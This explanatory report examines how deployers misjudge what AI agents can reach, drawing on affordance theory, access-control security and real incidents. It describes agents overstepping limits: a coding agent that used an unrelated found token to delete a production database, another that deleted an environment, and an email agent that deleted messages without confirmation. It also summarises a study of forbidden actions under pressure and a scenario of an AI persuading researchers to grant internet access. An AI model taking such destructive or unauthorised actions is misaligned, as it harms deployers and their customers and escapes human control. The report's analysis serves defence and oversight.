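# Gaps between what deployers believe an AI system can do and what it can do

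## What it means for a deployed system to be able to do something

Organisations now use AI systems to answer customers, write software, handle claims and run parts of their computer networks. The people who run these systems can underestimate or overestimate what the systems can do. For example, a system may be able to reach a database because its password grants more access than anyone remembers, or it may lack an ability that its owner has built a service on. The literature on both mistakes is scattered. Its concepts come from perceptual psychology, interface design, the philosophy of action, computer security and the testing of AI models, and the same word can mean different things in different fields.

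A *model* is the trained network alone. It takes in text, images or sound and produces more of the same, and it has no other effect on the world until somebody connects it to something. A *system* is a model together with its prompts, tools, data, credentials and surroundings. A *tool* is a program that the model can call. The software around the model lists the tools in the model's input, with a name, description and format for each. The model writes a request that names a tool, and the software runs that tool and adds the result to the model's input. A *credential* is the password or key the software uses to access another program, such as a database. The credential may never appear in the model's input, but any call the model makes through it can do whatever the credential allows.

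An *agent* is a system that takes actions in steps towards a goal by calling tools. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that there is no consensus on the word's definition. Its first version listed the model, instructions, memory, planning, tools and communication protocols as an agent's components. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an update of 20 May 2026 added access controls, guardrails, human approvals and logging. Including these seems right, because the same model with the same tools can do more if a company removes an approval step.

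*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a *provider* as whoever develops a system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, and a *deployer* as whoever uses a system under their own authority for anything other than private purposes. The *integrator* is whoever connects a model to tools and data, for which the Act's nearest term is "downstream provider". The integrator and the deployer are often the same organisation.

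A hypothetical online shop deploys a customer-service agent with three tools: one looks up orders, one issues refunds of up to £50 per call, and one searches the shop's help pages. The tools access the shop's computers through a service account, which is an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. The agent inherited this account from an older program. The shop's managers would say the agent can do three things, one for each tool, but none of them has checked what the older program used the account for.

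### Affordances and the information about them

The psychologist J. J. Gibson used the word *affordance* for what the environment makes possible for a creature. Stairs, for example, afford climbing. In *Technology Affordances*, Gaver (1991) applied the idea to the design of computer interfaces. He stressed that an affordance depends on the actor as well as the object, since a cat door affords passage to a cat but not to a person. He also stressed that an affordance exists whether or not anyone perceives it, as when a pit hidden by brush still affords falling.

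If an affordance is separate from the information about it, either can exist without the other, and Gaver distinguishes four cases. An affordance is *perceptible* when information about it is available, as when a vertical handle on an unlocked door suggests pulling. It is *hidden* when there is no such information and people have to infer it from other evidence, as with the concealed pit. It is *false* when the information suggests an action that isn't possible, such as pulling a vertical handle on a locked door, and people may try the action by mistake. When there is neither an affordance nor any information suggesting one, people usually don't think of the action, which Gaver calls a *correct rejection*.

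Later writers shifted the focus from information to belief. *Agentic Social Affordance Framework (ASAF)* (2026) recounts how Donald Norman separated what an object allows from what its users believe it allows, and how Nagy and Neff (2015) argued that beliefs about a technology shape people's behaviour as much as how it actually works. Belief is the right criterion for a deployer. The list of everything the service account may do is probably in an administrator's console, so in Gaver's terms the information is available. But if nobody responsible has opened the console, the shop will make its decisions as though the list did not exist. For a deployer, a hidden affordance is one that the people responsible don't know about, even if they could learn about it in an hour's reading.

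Redrawn in this way, with the shop agent in each cell, the table looks like this:

| | The deployer believes that the agent can do it | The deployer does not believe that the agent can do it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can do it | Perceptible: look up an order by its number | Hidden: cancel an order. The older program cancelled orders with the same account, and the lookup tool passes on to the database whatever command the model writes |
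| The agent cannot do it | False: refund an order that the customer paid for with a gift card. The payment service rejects such refunds | Correct rejection: change the price of a product. The account has no access to prices, and nobody supposes that it has |

The new table also differs from Gaver's in that the belief and the action belong to different parties. At Gaver's door, the same person perceives the handle and pulls it. In the shop, the managers hold the belief, but the agent acts and has its own sources of information. Suppose the model writes a faulty command and the database returns an error message listing the valid ones, including "cancel". The model can now read that orders can be cancelled, but the managers know no more than before. The agent can also find out that it lacks an ability the managers think it has. When a gift-card refund fails, the agent learns this immediately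 from the failed call, but the managers may go on believing for months that such refunds work if nobody reads the logs.

A tool that runs programs adds little to what a system can do if its model writes bad code, and a great deal if the model writes good code. So a deployer who replaces the model with a better one may expand what the system can do without changing any tools or access rules.

### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

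"The agent can cancel an order" is still ambiguous. It could mean that the agent can do so now, that it could after some preparation, or that it could if somebody gave it the means. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, Apollo Research, November 2023) defines each of these readings. It uses "affordances" for the resources and opportunities in the environment that are available to a system for influencing the world, such as internet access, and classifies capabilities by which affordances are assumed.

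A system's *absolute capabilities* are the behaviours it could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its *contextual capabilities* are those it could exhibit with the affordances it has now. Its *reachable capabilities* are the contextual ones plus those it could exhibit with further affordances it could eventually obtain from its current situation.

Sharkey and colleagues illustrate the outer set with a trained system in cold storage, saved on a disk that no machine has loaded. It is absolutely capable of behaving as a chatbot. It is not contextually capable of it, nor reachably so, since a file on a shelf cannot load itself. For the middle set they take GPT-4, which might not manage to add two six-digit numbers unaided but which, if it could browse the web, could find its way to a calculator there. Six-digit addition was then reachable for it without being contextual. (Current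 models add such numbers without help, but the definition does not hang on the example.)

In symbols, write F(*a*) for the behaviours that a system could exhibit with a set of affordances *a*, and *a*₀ for the affordances it has at present. Then:

- contextual capabilities: C = F(*a*₀)
- reachable capabilities: R = the union of F(*a*) over every *a* that the system could bring about starting from *a*₀
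- absolute capabilities: A = the union of F(*a*) over every *a* whatever

Each set contains the one before it. When a deployer adds a tool or opens a network connection, C and R may grow while A stays the same. Training can enlarge A and leave the others almost unchanged, as long as the model being trained can only predict the next piece of text.

Sharkey and colleagues define a system slightly more narrowly than ordinary usage does. Their definition covers the model, its prompts and the databases from which it retrieves text, but counts tools and connections as affordances. They include prompts because a prompt can change what the system is capable of. For example, a model with no skill at breaking into computers may acquire some if its prompt contains the manual for a hacking program. Installing a tool therefore tends to change both the affordances, by adding a connection, and the system,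 by adding the instructions that come with the tool.

Philosophers have long made a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes two trained tennis players, one standing at the service line with a racquet and ball, and the other miles from any court with neither. Both have the *general* ability to serve, but only the player at the line has the *specific* ability. General ability corresponds roughly to absolute capability, and specific ability to contextual capability. The example has no counterpart to reachable capability, but a player without a racquet who is standing next to a shop that sells them would be one.

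The absolute notion of capability is too broad if any hypothetical affordance counts. One can imagine a machine that performs a task at the press of a button, and then every system that can press a button is absolutely capable of the task. In a later Apollo Research report on loss of control over AI, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) define a system's capabilities more restrictively, as what it can do under ideal conditions, with sufficient resources and with optimal *elicitation*, the deliberate effort to bring out its best performance. The breadth of the absolute notion matters little to a deployer, who is asking about a particular system in particular surroundings.

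### What a system can do and what it tends to do

None of these sets shows what a system will do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capabilities as what a subject can do and propensities as what it tends to do. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, which usually refused requests for harmful text politely but produced the text for users who found the right wording, a "jailbreak". The model had the capability all along but also had a propensity not to use it.

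*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference between capabilities and propensities mathematically. The usual model of a capability, which comes from educational testing, puts the chance of success on a task at σ(*a*(θ − *b*)). Here θ is the level of ability, *b* is the difficulty of the task, *a* is the steepness of the curve, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success, but too much or too little of a propensity, such as willingness to take risks, can. One of the paper's test items offers $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of one half, or $500 with a probability of 1%. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A system that avoids risk chooses the $10 and a reckless one chooses the $500, so only a system between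 the two chooses well.

They therefore multiply two curves, one that rises at a lower limit *l* and one that falls at an upper limit *u*:

P(success) = *K* · σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) · σ(*a*(*u* − θ))

where θ now stands for the strength of the propensity and *K* scales the peak to 1. If the upper limit moves off to infinity, the last factor becomes 1 and the ordinary capability curve is left. On this account a capability is the special case in which there is no such thing as too much. The team tested the model on six families of language models, which they pushed towards one pole or the other on traits such as risk aversion, using questions easy enough that ability would not decide the outcome. Propensities they estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks they had held back, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either did alone.

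The practical danger for the shop is inferring what the agent can do from what it tends to do. Suppose the agent has handled 40,000 conversations and has never cancelled an order. That record is evidence of its propensity with its present prompt and the customers it has met so far, but it is poor evidence that the agent can't cancel orders. Sharkey and colleagues point out that one instance in any setting proves a capability, while establishing a propensity takes a representative sample of settings, and that observing behaviour alone cannot conclusively show that a capability is missing.

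The EU has adopted the three-way division. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose models that carry systemic risk, lists capabilities, propensities and affordances separately as sources of that risk. It puts the ability to use tools under capabilities, access to tools under affordances and, less obviously, a lack of reliability under propensities. An agent that finds the right order nine times in ten has the capability, though that may not matter to a customer whose order it gets wrong.

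Other sources use these terms differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability framework, which comes from Singapore's government technology agency. It also cites Gaver, but it defines affordances as the components and design of the system, including its instructions, its access controls and the language model itself. It defines capabilities as the actions the system can execute autonomously with the tools and resources it has. That is close to Apollo's contextual capability, and the framework has no equivalent of absolute capability. It lists "Internet and search access" as a capability, while Sharkey and colleagues treat internet access as a textbook example of an affordance. IMDA adds another usage, in which an agent's "action-space (or authority, capabilities)" is the range of actions it is *permitted*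 to take. A supplier's list of "capabilities" may thus describe what a model could do at its best, what the installed product can do today, or what somebody has allowed it to do, and a buyer has to ask which. This report uses Apollo's definitions from here on.

### The gap in two directions

Let R be the set of a system's reachable capabilities and B the set of things that its deployer believes it can do. The gap between belief and fact then consists of two set differences:

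- R \ B, what the system can reach and the deployer does not believe it can do
- B \ R, what the deployer believes it can do and the system cannot reach

Cancelling an order is in R \ B, the set of tasks the system can do but its deployers don't believe it can, while refunding a gift-card order is in B \ R, the set of tasks they believe it can do but it can't. People most often picture these errors as hidden and false affordances, but each set also includes mistakes about the model. An ability that nobody has tested for is in R \ B even if every connection is on record. If deployers expect the system to issue partial refunds but the model can't work them out, that task is in B \ R even though the refund tool works.

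R is a better choice than contextual capabilities (C), which leave out too much, or absolute capabilities (A), which include too much. If an agent can create a new account for itself, then for most purposes of the people who worry about it, the agent already has whatever capabilities that account would bring. A deployer who looks only at the agent's current affordances will miss them. Under A, the system in cold storage would count as a chatbot, and a shop that correctly believes its agent cannot change prices would be counted as wrong because the agent could change them under some other arrangement.

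Both differences, unrecognised capabilities and false expectations, are needed because either one can trivially be empty. A deployer who assumes that the system can do anything has no unrecognised capabilities but many false expectations, and the reverse is true of one who assumes that it can do nothing. The number of items in either set doesn't mean much, since "cancel an order" is one capability, or a hundred thousand if each order counts separately. The important things are the consequences of the items and whether anybody acts on the mistake.

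The wording of a belief can hide part of the gap. The managers believe that the shop agent can "look up orders", and they were probably thinking of the order that a customer is asking about. If the tool will fetch any order in the database, the agent can also read out one customer's address to another, and "look up orders" describes both actions. Khoo and colleagues see the same difficulty in lists of tools, since a single connector to the code-hosting service GitHub lets an agent read other people's proposed changes and also commit its own code. A deployer who has checked every tool on a list may therefore not have checked every action the agent can take.

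### An agent with no email tool

Another agent prepares sales reports. Its only tool runs Python programs, so it has no email tool. Can it send email?

An agent that can run Python but has no email tool may still be able to send email. A program sends email by connecting to a mail server and handing over a message in the right format. Python includes a module for this, and any competent model can write the few lines needed. Whether they work depends on the agent's environment. If the machine can reach a company mail server that accepts messages from any computer in the building, the agent can send email now, and the capability is contextual. If the server requires a password, but the agent can read one in a file or open an account with a web mail service, the capability is reachable. If the machine has no network connection and the agent has no way of getting one, the capability is merely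 absolute. Even then, it matters what happens to the agent's files. If another program sends out everything in the reports folder each night, the agent can save a message there and wait for it to be sent.

Four companies could therefore install the same agent with the same tool list and get four different answers about what it can do. This is a problem for any account that infers an agent's capabilities from its tools. IMDA's action-space depends mainly on the tools an agent may use, though IMDA recognises one form of the problem in its guidance: an agent whose tool is a whole computer with a browser can take any action that a person could take there, without specifically defined tools. A tool that runs arbitrary code poses much the same problem.

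Stix and colleagues also use email as an example. They write that a system can exercise its capability to communicate by email if it has the infrastructure to send and receive messages, and cannot otherwise. This is correct as a statement about affordances, and it holds for the reporting agent. But deployers can overlook that infrastructure if they look only for tools labelled as email. The reporting agent had a Python installation and an open network port, which were enough, and the people involved may never have thought about email.

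They also separate affordances from permissions, which are the actions that the access rules allow a system to take directly. A system may be able to read a social media site but lack permission to post, or have permission to post but no way to reach the site. An agent's *authority* covers every effect it can bring about, whether directly or through other programs and people. It therefore includes the nightly mailing of the reports folder, which is outside the agent's permissions.

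### How far "reachable" reaches

An obvious objection is that R has no clear boundary. Sharkey and colleagues include affordances that a system could "eventually" make available, which sets no limit on time, the number of steps or the likelihood of success. In their own extreme example, a dangerous system's only link to the outside is a single terminal at which researchers talk to it. If it is capable enough, it may persuade them to give it internet access, so its reachable capabilities are large even though its contextual ones are tiny. But if other people's decisions count as things a system can obtain, it is hard to say what to exclude. An employee could raise the shop agent's refund limit or give it access to prices. On a loose enough reading, R is nearly as large as A, and distinguishing between them no longer helps a deployer.

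The complaint is right that there is no single, sharp set of capabilities, but a deployer can repair the definition by stating the limits it leaves out. Gaver's paper describes a *sequential affordance*, in which acting on one affordance reveals the next. A door handle looks graspable, grasping it reveals that it turns, and turning it reveals that the door can be pulled. Software capabilities form similar chains, and one can count the links. For the shop agent, a usable boundary is "within one conversation, without help from any employee, at least once in a thousand attempts." Cancelling an order falls within that boundary, but getting someone to raise the refund limit does not.

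Philosophers of action find a similar vagueness in human abilities. Kittle, in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, distinguishes abilities that a person can have without an opportunity to use them from abilities that hold across a wide range of circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats the second kind as a matter of degree. A player who can serve only on windless days has a narrow ability. The encyclopedia also distinguishes the "simple" sense in which anyone who rolls a six was able to roll it from an ability that involves some control over the result, though this difference may also be one of degree.

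What should count as an ability depends on which kind of gap one is looking for. For unrecognised capabilities, a generous reading is safer. If the agent could cancel the wrong order once in a thousand attempts, by luck or with an employee's unwitting help, the shop would want to know. For capabilities that the shop relies on, only a strict reading makes sense. Under the generous one, the agent *can* refund a gift-card order, because it could ask someone in accounts to do it by hand. The shop's false belief would then be counted as correct, even though the customer would still be waiting for the money.

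Using two boundaries leaves some actions between them, reachable on the generous reading but not on the strict one. For these actions, a plain yes and a plain no are both wrong. The managers would do better to record the condition along with the action, for example that the agent can get a gift-card refund made if someone in accounts agrees to make it. It is much harder to estimate how likely people are to agree to such requests, and how much a more persuasive model would raise the odds, than to establish what the database will accept. Stix and colleagues advise deployers to allow for the possibility that future systems will manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access, but they do not estimate how often this would work.

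## Permissions, and what they let a system bring about

An agent may already have more access than its deployer intended, so it may never need to persuade anyone to give it more. It can get access in several ways. An administrator can create an account for the agent and choose what the account may do. The agent can work under its user's login, which lets it open whatever that user can open. It can take over a service account from an older program, as the shop agent did. It can also find and use a password or key that someone has left in a file.

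Only a new account requires someone to decide what the agent should be able to do. Someone already chose the permissions on a borrowed login for a human employee, and those on an inherited account for another program. Nobody makes any decision about a forgotten key. A deployer who asks for a list of the agent's access will therefore tend to get the settings of the account in the agent's name, and little about the rest.

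### Permission and authority

A full list of an agent's accounts and keys would still leave out part of what it can do, because it can also have effects through other programs. Those effects belong to its authority but not to its permissions, a distinction that *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro) draws for computer programs in general.

Their example has two programs, called Alice and Bob, and a system file. The rules let Alice read the file and send messages to Bob, but they don't let Bob read the file. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without the permission, and neither program has broken a rule. Bob's authority depends on Alice's behavior as well as on the rules, because Bob can't get the text unless Alice sends it.

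An administrator can read current permissions off a settings page, but has to estimate authority. Miller and Shapiro describe a cautious method that looks only at permissions and assumes every program will do anything it is permitted to do. If no chain of permitted interactions connects a program to a file, the program can't affect the file; otherwise, it might. Considering how some of the programs behave can narrow the estimate. For example, someone who has checked that Alice's code never forwards anything can rule out Bob affecting the file through Alice, but only as long as Alice's behavior doesn't change.

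The shop agent's service account can change any record in the order database. Suppose the warehouse runs a separate program that prints a shipping label for every order marked "paid". The agent has no permission to use the warehouse program, and none of its tools mentions shipping. But if it marks an unpaid order as paid, the warehouse will send the goods. A printout of the account's permissions would not list "send goods to a customer". The managers would discover it only by asking which other programs read the order database. (An agent's own tools can also combine to produce effects that none of them has alone.)

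Whether something counts as a permission depends on whose rules one reads. The shop agent has no permission to cancel orders according to its list of tools, but it does according to the database's rules, because its account may run the cancel command. Miller and Shapiro point out that authority does not vary in this way. The agent can get an order cancelled whichever rules one reads.

### Least privilege

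Computer security has had a rule against excess access since 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder published the principle of *least privilege*. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as requiring every entity to work with only the privileges its task needs.

Miller and Shapiro note that "privilege" in "least privilege" could mean either permission or authority, and that the difference is enormous. Suppose the shop restricts the service account to reading orders and writing in their comments field. That may be close to the least permission the job needs. But if the warehouse program treats the comment "resend" as a request for a replacement, the agent can still send out free goods.

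Ordinary computers fall far short of either version of the principle. Miller and Shapiro give the example of a game of Solitaire, which needs only to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save one file. On common operating systems, it runs with all the authority of the person playing. It could search that person's email for information to sell without breaking any of the system's rules.

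They trace the excess to the way people hand work to programs, and compare two Unix commands that both copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user's command line passes two names to the copying program, as text. The program has to find and open the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command line opens the two files first and hands them over already open. The program could then do its job with no permission to open anything else. (On existing systems it gets the user's full authority anyway.)

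The shop's lookup tool works like the first command. The model passes along an order number, or any other text, and the tool acts on it with an account that can open every order. The shop could copy the second command instead. Its website tracks which customer has logged in, so it could fetch that customer's orders and give the agent only those. The agent might still misread an order, but it couldn't reveal another customer's address.

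This works because the shop knows in advance which orders a conversation will concern. It is harder for a coding agent that has to find out why a program fails, since nobody yet knows which files matter. Part of such an agent's appeal is that it finds the relevant files itself, so its deployer, unlike the owner of a Solitaire program, has a reason to give it broad access.

### The confused deputy

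A program with too much access can do damage without any fault in its code and without anybody breaking in. The standard example comes from Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, who calls it a "nearly true story". It took place in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute. They could also name a file in which the compiler would write debugging information.
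2. The compiler kept statistics about its use in a file in its home directory. To make this possible, the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory.
3. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL.
4. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging information.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence, and allowed it. The debugging information replaced the billing records.

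The compiler was acting for two parties. It had the customer's authority to write the debugging file and the company's licence to write the statistics, but when it asked to open a file, it could not indicate which of the two it meant to use. Hardy considered having it refuse certain file names, but some customers might have a good reason to write in that directory, and BILL was not the only sensitive file there. The staff then added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

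Hardy's solution resembles the second copying command. The customer passes the compiler a reference to a file the customer can write to, and the compiler separately holds a reference to the statistics file. A customer without access to BILL has no reference to it to pass. In computer security, such a reference is called a "capability", a term unrelated to what a model is capable of.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro use the term *ambient authority* for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world in which doors have no keys and open for anyone who is permitted to enter. Someone who walks through such a door never has to consider on whose behalf it opened. Keys can help the holder keep different purposes separate, but only if the holder remembers what each key is for. A person who tries every key until one works can still become a confused deputy.

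The shop agent's authority over orders is ambient. Suppose a customer asks it to cancel order 48213, which belongs to someone else. The customer has no access to the database, but the agent writes the cancel command, the tool sends it under the shop's service account, and the database carries it out on that account's authority.

A language model makes a worse deputy than Hardy's compiler in one respect. The compiler received the file name in a known place in the customer's command, while the shop's model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's messages and help pages as one input, and any of these can name an order. A check outside the model that compares the order with the customer's login doesn't rely on the model to distinguish these sources.

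### A token for domain names

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which its customers were using. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The company's founder, Crane, gives this account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the service for testing, when it encountered a credential that didn't match. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's software. It searched for an API token, a key that programs use to identify themselves, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a single request, and nine seconds later the production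 data was gone, apparently along with the backups in the same volume. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy, and the next morning rental firms had no record of bookings for customers who were already at the counter.

Reports differ over how the agent got its access. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, PocketOS let the agent operate with production-level access, which suggests the company granted it deliberately. Statements from PocketOS and Railway suggest instead that the agent found a token it was not meant to use. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of the company's services, and writes that he had no idea it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the agent found the token on the user's machine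 and adds that it had account-wide access, the broadest of the four levels available.

The statements conflict on whether Crane could have chosen a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, or to one project and even one environment within it, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious. A token limited to the staging environment would have protected the production data. But Crane needed a token for managing domains, and none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited by operation. If the domains belonged to the production environment, a token limited to that environment might still have been able to delete its database.

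Both accounts describe an affordance that was hidden from the deployer. Railway could have told anyone what the token allowed, but nobody at PocketOS knew. Crane writes that they would never have stored the token if they had known. Railway's dashboard may have made the mistake easier, because it gave users 48 hours to undo deleting a volume, while the same deletion through the API took effect at once. Someone who knew Railway only from the dashboard would have had the wrong idea of what a program could do through the API.

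Crane also underestimated what Railway could recover. The company keeps emergency backups at another site whether or not a customer sets any up, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Both companies confirmed that Railway restored the data, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Railway also extended the 48-hour delay to its API.

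Crane's title refers to the agent's reply when he asked it for an explanation. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. The reply is weak evidence about what led to the deletion, because the model produced it afterwards in answer to an accusing question. It is better evidence that the rules were in the model's input, and Crane confirms that they match Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own.

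The agent took a token from a file unrelated to its task and used it for something other than the token's purpose. This mistake was closer to trying keys until one works than to that of Hardy's confused deputy, because nobody gave the agent the name of the wrong volume and it selected a key itself.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's own connection for AI tools, which has short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent confined to this connection can do only what its tools do, but Abdelwahab overstates the protection in writing that an agent therefore cannot "go rogue". The PocketOS agent went around the intended tools with a key from the disk, and another agent could do the same on any machine where someone has left such a key.

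### Working under an employee's access

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was interrupted. The *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

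Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The fault lay in a role, a set of permissions that a person or program can take on, and Amazon maintains that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon says the event affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the event. By default, Kiro requests authorisation before acting, but the employee involved had broader permissions, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

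The two accounts are largely compatible. The newspaper describes what the agent did, while Amazon explains why it was able to do it. Amazon's statement doesn't address the reported plan to delete the environment. It also gives no details of the role, so outsiders can't tell how far the role's settings departed from what Amazon intended. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to production systems, which suggests that the problem went beyond one wrong setting. Amazon apparently no longer wanted one employee's access to be enough, whether the employee or an agent was using it.

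A borrowed login can also expose information. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions from a company's documents, emails and chats. Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents* recounts a November 2024 Business Insider report that customers had found Copilot could show employees HR documents and the chief executive's emails. Copilot retrieves only what the person asking already has permission to open, so Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* places the fault with the customers' IT departments.

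The employees had held these permissions all along. Collab365's *Copilot exposes overshared SharePoint libraries* explains that the problem went unnoticed because people kept to familiar folders and didn't run broad searches. Without Copilot, an employee would have had to suspect that a salary file existed and look for it, but with Copilot, a question about salaries might be enough. Microsoft still says Copilot follows a customer's existing permissions, and it now offers tools to look for files that too many people can open.

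A later Copilot fault came from a control that didn't work rather than a wrong belief about permissions. Microsoft's customers can label emails "confidential" and set a policy that keeps Copilot from processing them. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that a code error led Copilot to summarise labelled emails in users' drafts and sent items anyway. Reviewing who could open which file, which would have uncovered the overshared HR documents, would have missed this fault because the settings were correct but the software didn't apply them. Only a test could have revealed it, such as labelling an email and asking Copilot about it.

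### Instructions and permissions

Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, ran an agent called OpenClaw on her own computer to help sort her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". Fortune (2026) quotes her shorter version of the instruction, "Confirm before acting". This worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but when she connected the agent to her main inbox in February 2026, it deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

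The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* gives Yue's explanation that the agent lost the instruction during context compaction. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the software replaces the older parts with a summary. If the summary omits an instruction, the model no longer has it. The larger inbox made this more likely, so the weeks of success on the small one were poor evidence of how the agent would behave on the larger one.

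An *instruction* is text in the model's input about what it should or shouldn't do. It affects what the system tends to do, but the model may misread or lose it. A permission is a rule that another program enforces regardless of what the model writes, so it affects what the system can do. To tell which one a safeguard is, a deployer can ask what would happen if the model wrote the forbidden request anyway. When Yue's agent wrote such a request, the mail service deleted the email. If the agent had had read-only access, the service would have returned an error.

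Read-only access would have been enough for making suggestions. Yue apparently meant to let the agent delete things once she had agreed, and for that she would have needed software that held each deletion until she approved it. PocketOS was in a similar position. Its agent had a token that allowed destructive commands and written rules against them, and Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". If the shop's managers tell their agent never to cancel an order, they make cancellations less likely, but the agent can still cancel orders.

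*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents overstep an instruction when their permissions don't prevent it. The researchers began with 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user asked. For each, they wrote a "contract" consisting of the instruction, the criteria for completing the task and the specific actions that fell outside the task. In one, the user asks the agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult an online forum. Posting on the forum from the user's account falls outside the task. The researchers then expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the kind of pressure on the agent.

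The team deliberately left the forbidden actions possible in the test environment and made sure that an agent could finish each task without them. A simulated user answered questions but volunteered nothing. Four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, attempted all 286 tasks in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model judged whether each run included a forbidden action. A human who checked 100 runs agreed with its judgment on 97.

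Agents took a forbidden action in 19.2% of runs. Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and program, the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, and the combinations that completed more tasks did not overstep less often. In one run, the user wanted a sales target from the agent's workspace. The agent, running Gemini 3.8 Flash, listed the computer's running processes, searched folders outside the workspace and read a private finance file before it ran out of steps.

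Zhang and colleagues also compared matched tasks that differed in the source of the pressure. Systems overstepped in 23.5% of runs with ordinary difficulties, such as a vague instruction or an approved procedure that takes longer than a shortcut, and in 17.6% of runs with malicious text planted in the environment. Neither Crane nor Yue describes an attacker. A deployer who guards only against attackers would therefore leave much of the problem in place.

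In the study, "authorization" means the scope of the user's instruction. The agent's permissions allowed every forbidden action, so the 19.2% measures the propensity to overstep rather than the ability. Zhang and colleagues infer that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them, but their design doesn't support this because they built the tasks from known failures and put some pressure into each, including malicious text in 118 of the 286. On the other hand, the judge looked only for the actions listed in the contract and could miss others. The figure shows that current models often overstep under pressure, but it doesn't give the rate for the shop agent.

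Runs in which the agent consulted the user before finishing had a lower rate, 14.0% against 21.6%. The team acknowledges that this is only a correlation. The simulated user also refused every forbidden proposal, whereas a busy person might approve some without reading them closely.

### Old errors and new users

Amazon called the Kiro interruption "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", according to a *Financial Times* report quoted by Gizmodo. Petri takes the same view of Copilot. This view has considerable merit. Hardy's compiler destroyed a billing file with no AI involved, and Railway's API would have carried out the same request from any script that held the token. Narrower permissions would probably have prevented the harm at PocketOS, at Amazon and in the companies that used Copilot, whatever the model did. People repairing such a system can use methods that are decades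 old.

The opposing claim is that agents change the problem because they use access that previously went unused. The overshared files are the clearest case, since the permissions had caused little visible trouble until Copilot arrived. Drawing on Railway's experience as a host, Abdelwahab similarly argues that agents work faster than people, take more steps, and act on an interpretation of the task that can drift. They may not recognize that a volume holds a running business's data, and after a mistake they tend to continue where a person would stop and ask for help. These are one company's impressions after an embarrassing week, and Abdelwahab offers no measurements.

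Both claims can be true, because a loose permission explains why an action was possible and the agent's behaviour explains why it happened. Of Miller and Shapiro's two ways of estimating authority, companies with overshared files were relying, probably without noticing, on the one that takes account of behaviour. Their employees could open the salary file but were unlikely to find it. When an assistant began to do the searching, that assumption about behaviour no longer held, even though the permissions hadn't changed. So calling the incidents ordinary errors is right about the repair but misleading about the risk, because a company that has never suffered from its loose permissions can't infer that it will be safe with them after it installs an agent.

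Even if agents were as careful as people, their speed alone would make misuse more frequent. Suppose the holder of a permission misuses it once in a million operations. An employee who performs 50 operations a day would take about 55 years to reach a million, while a group of agents that performs 50,000 a day would take 20 days.

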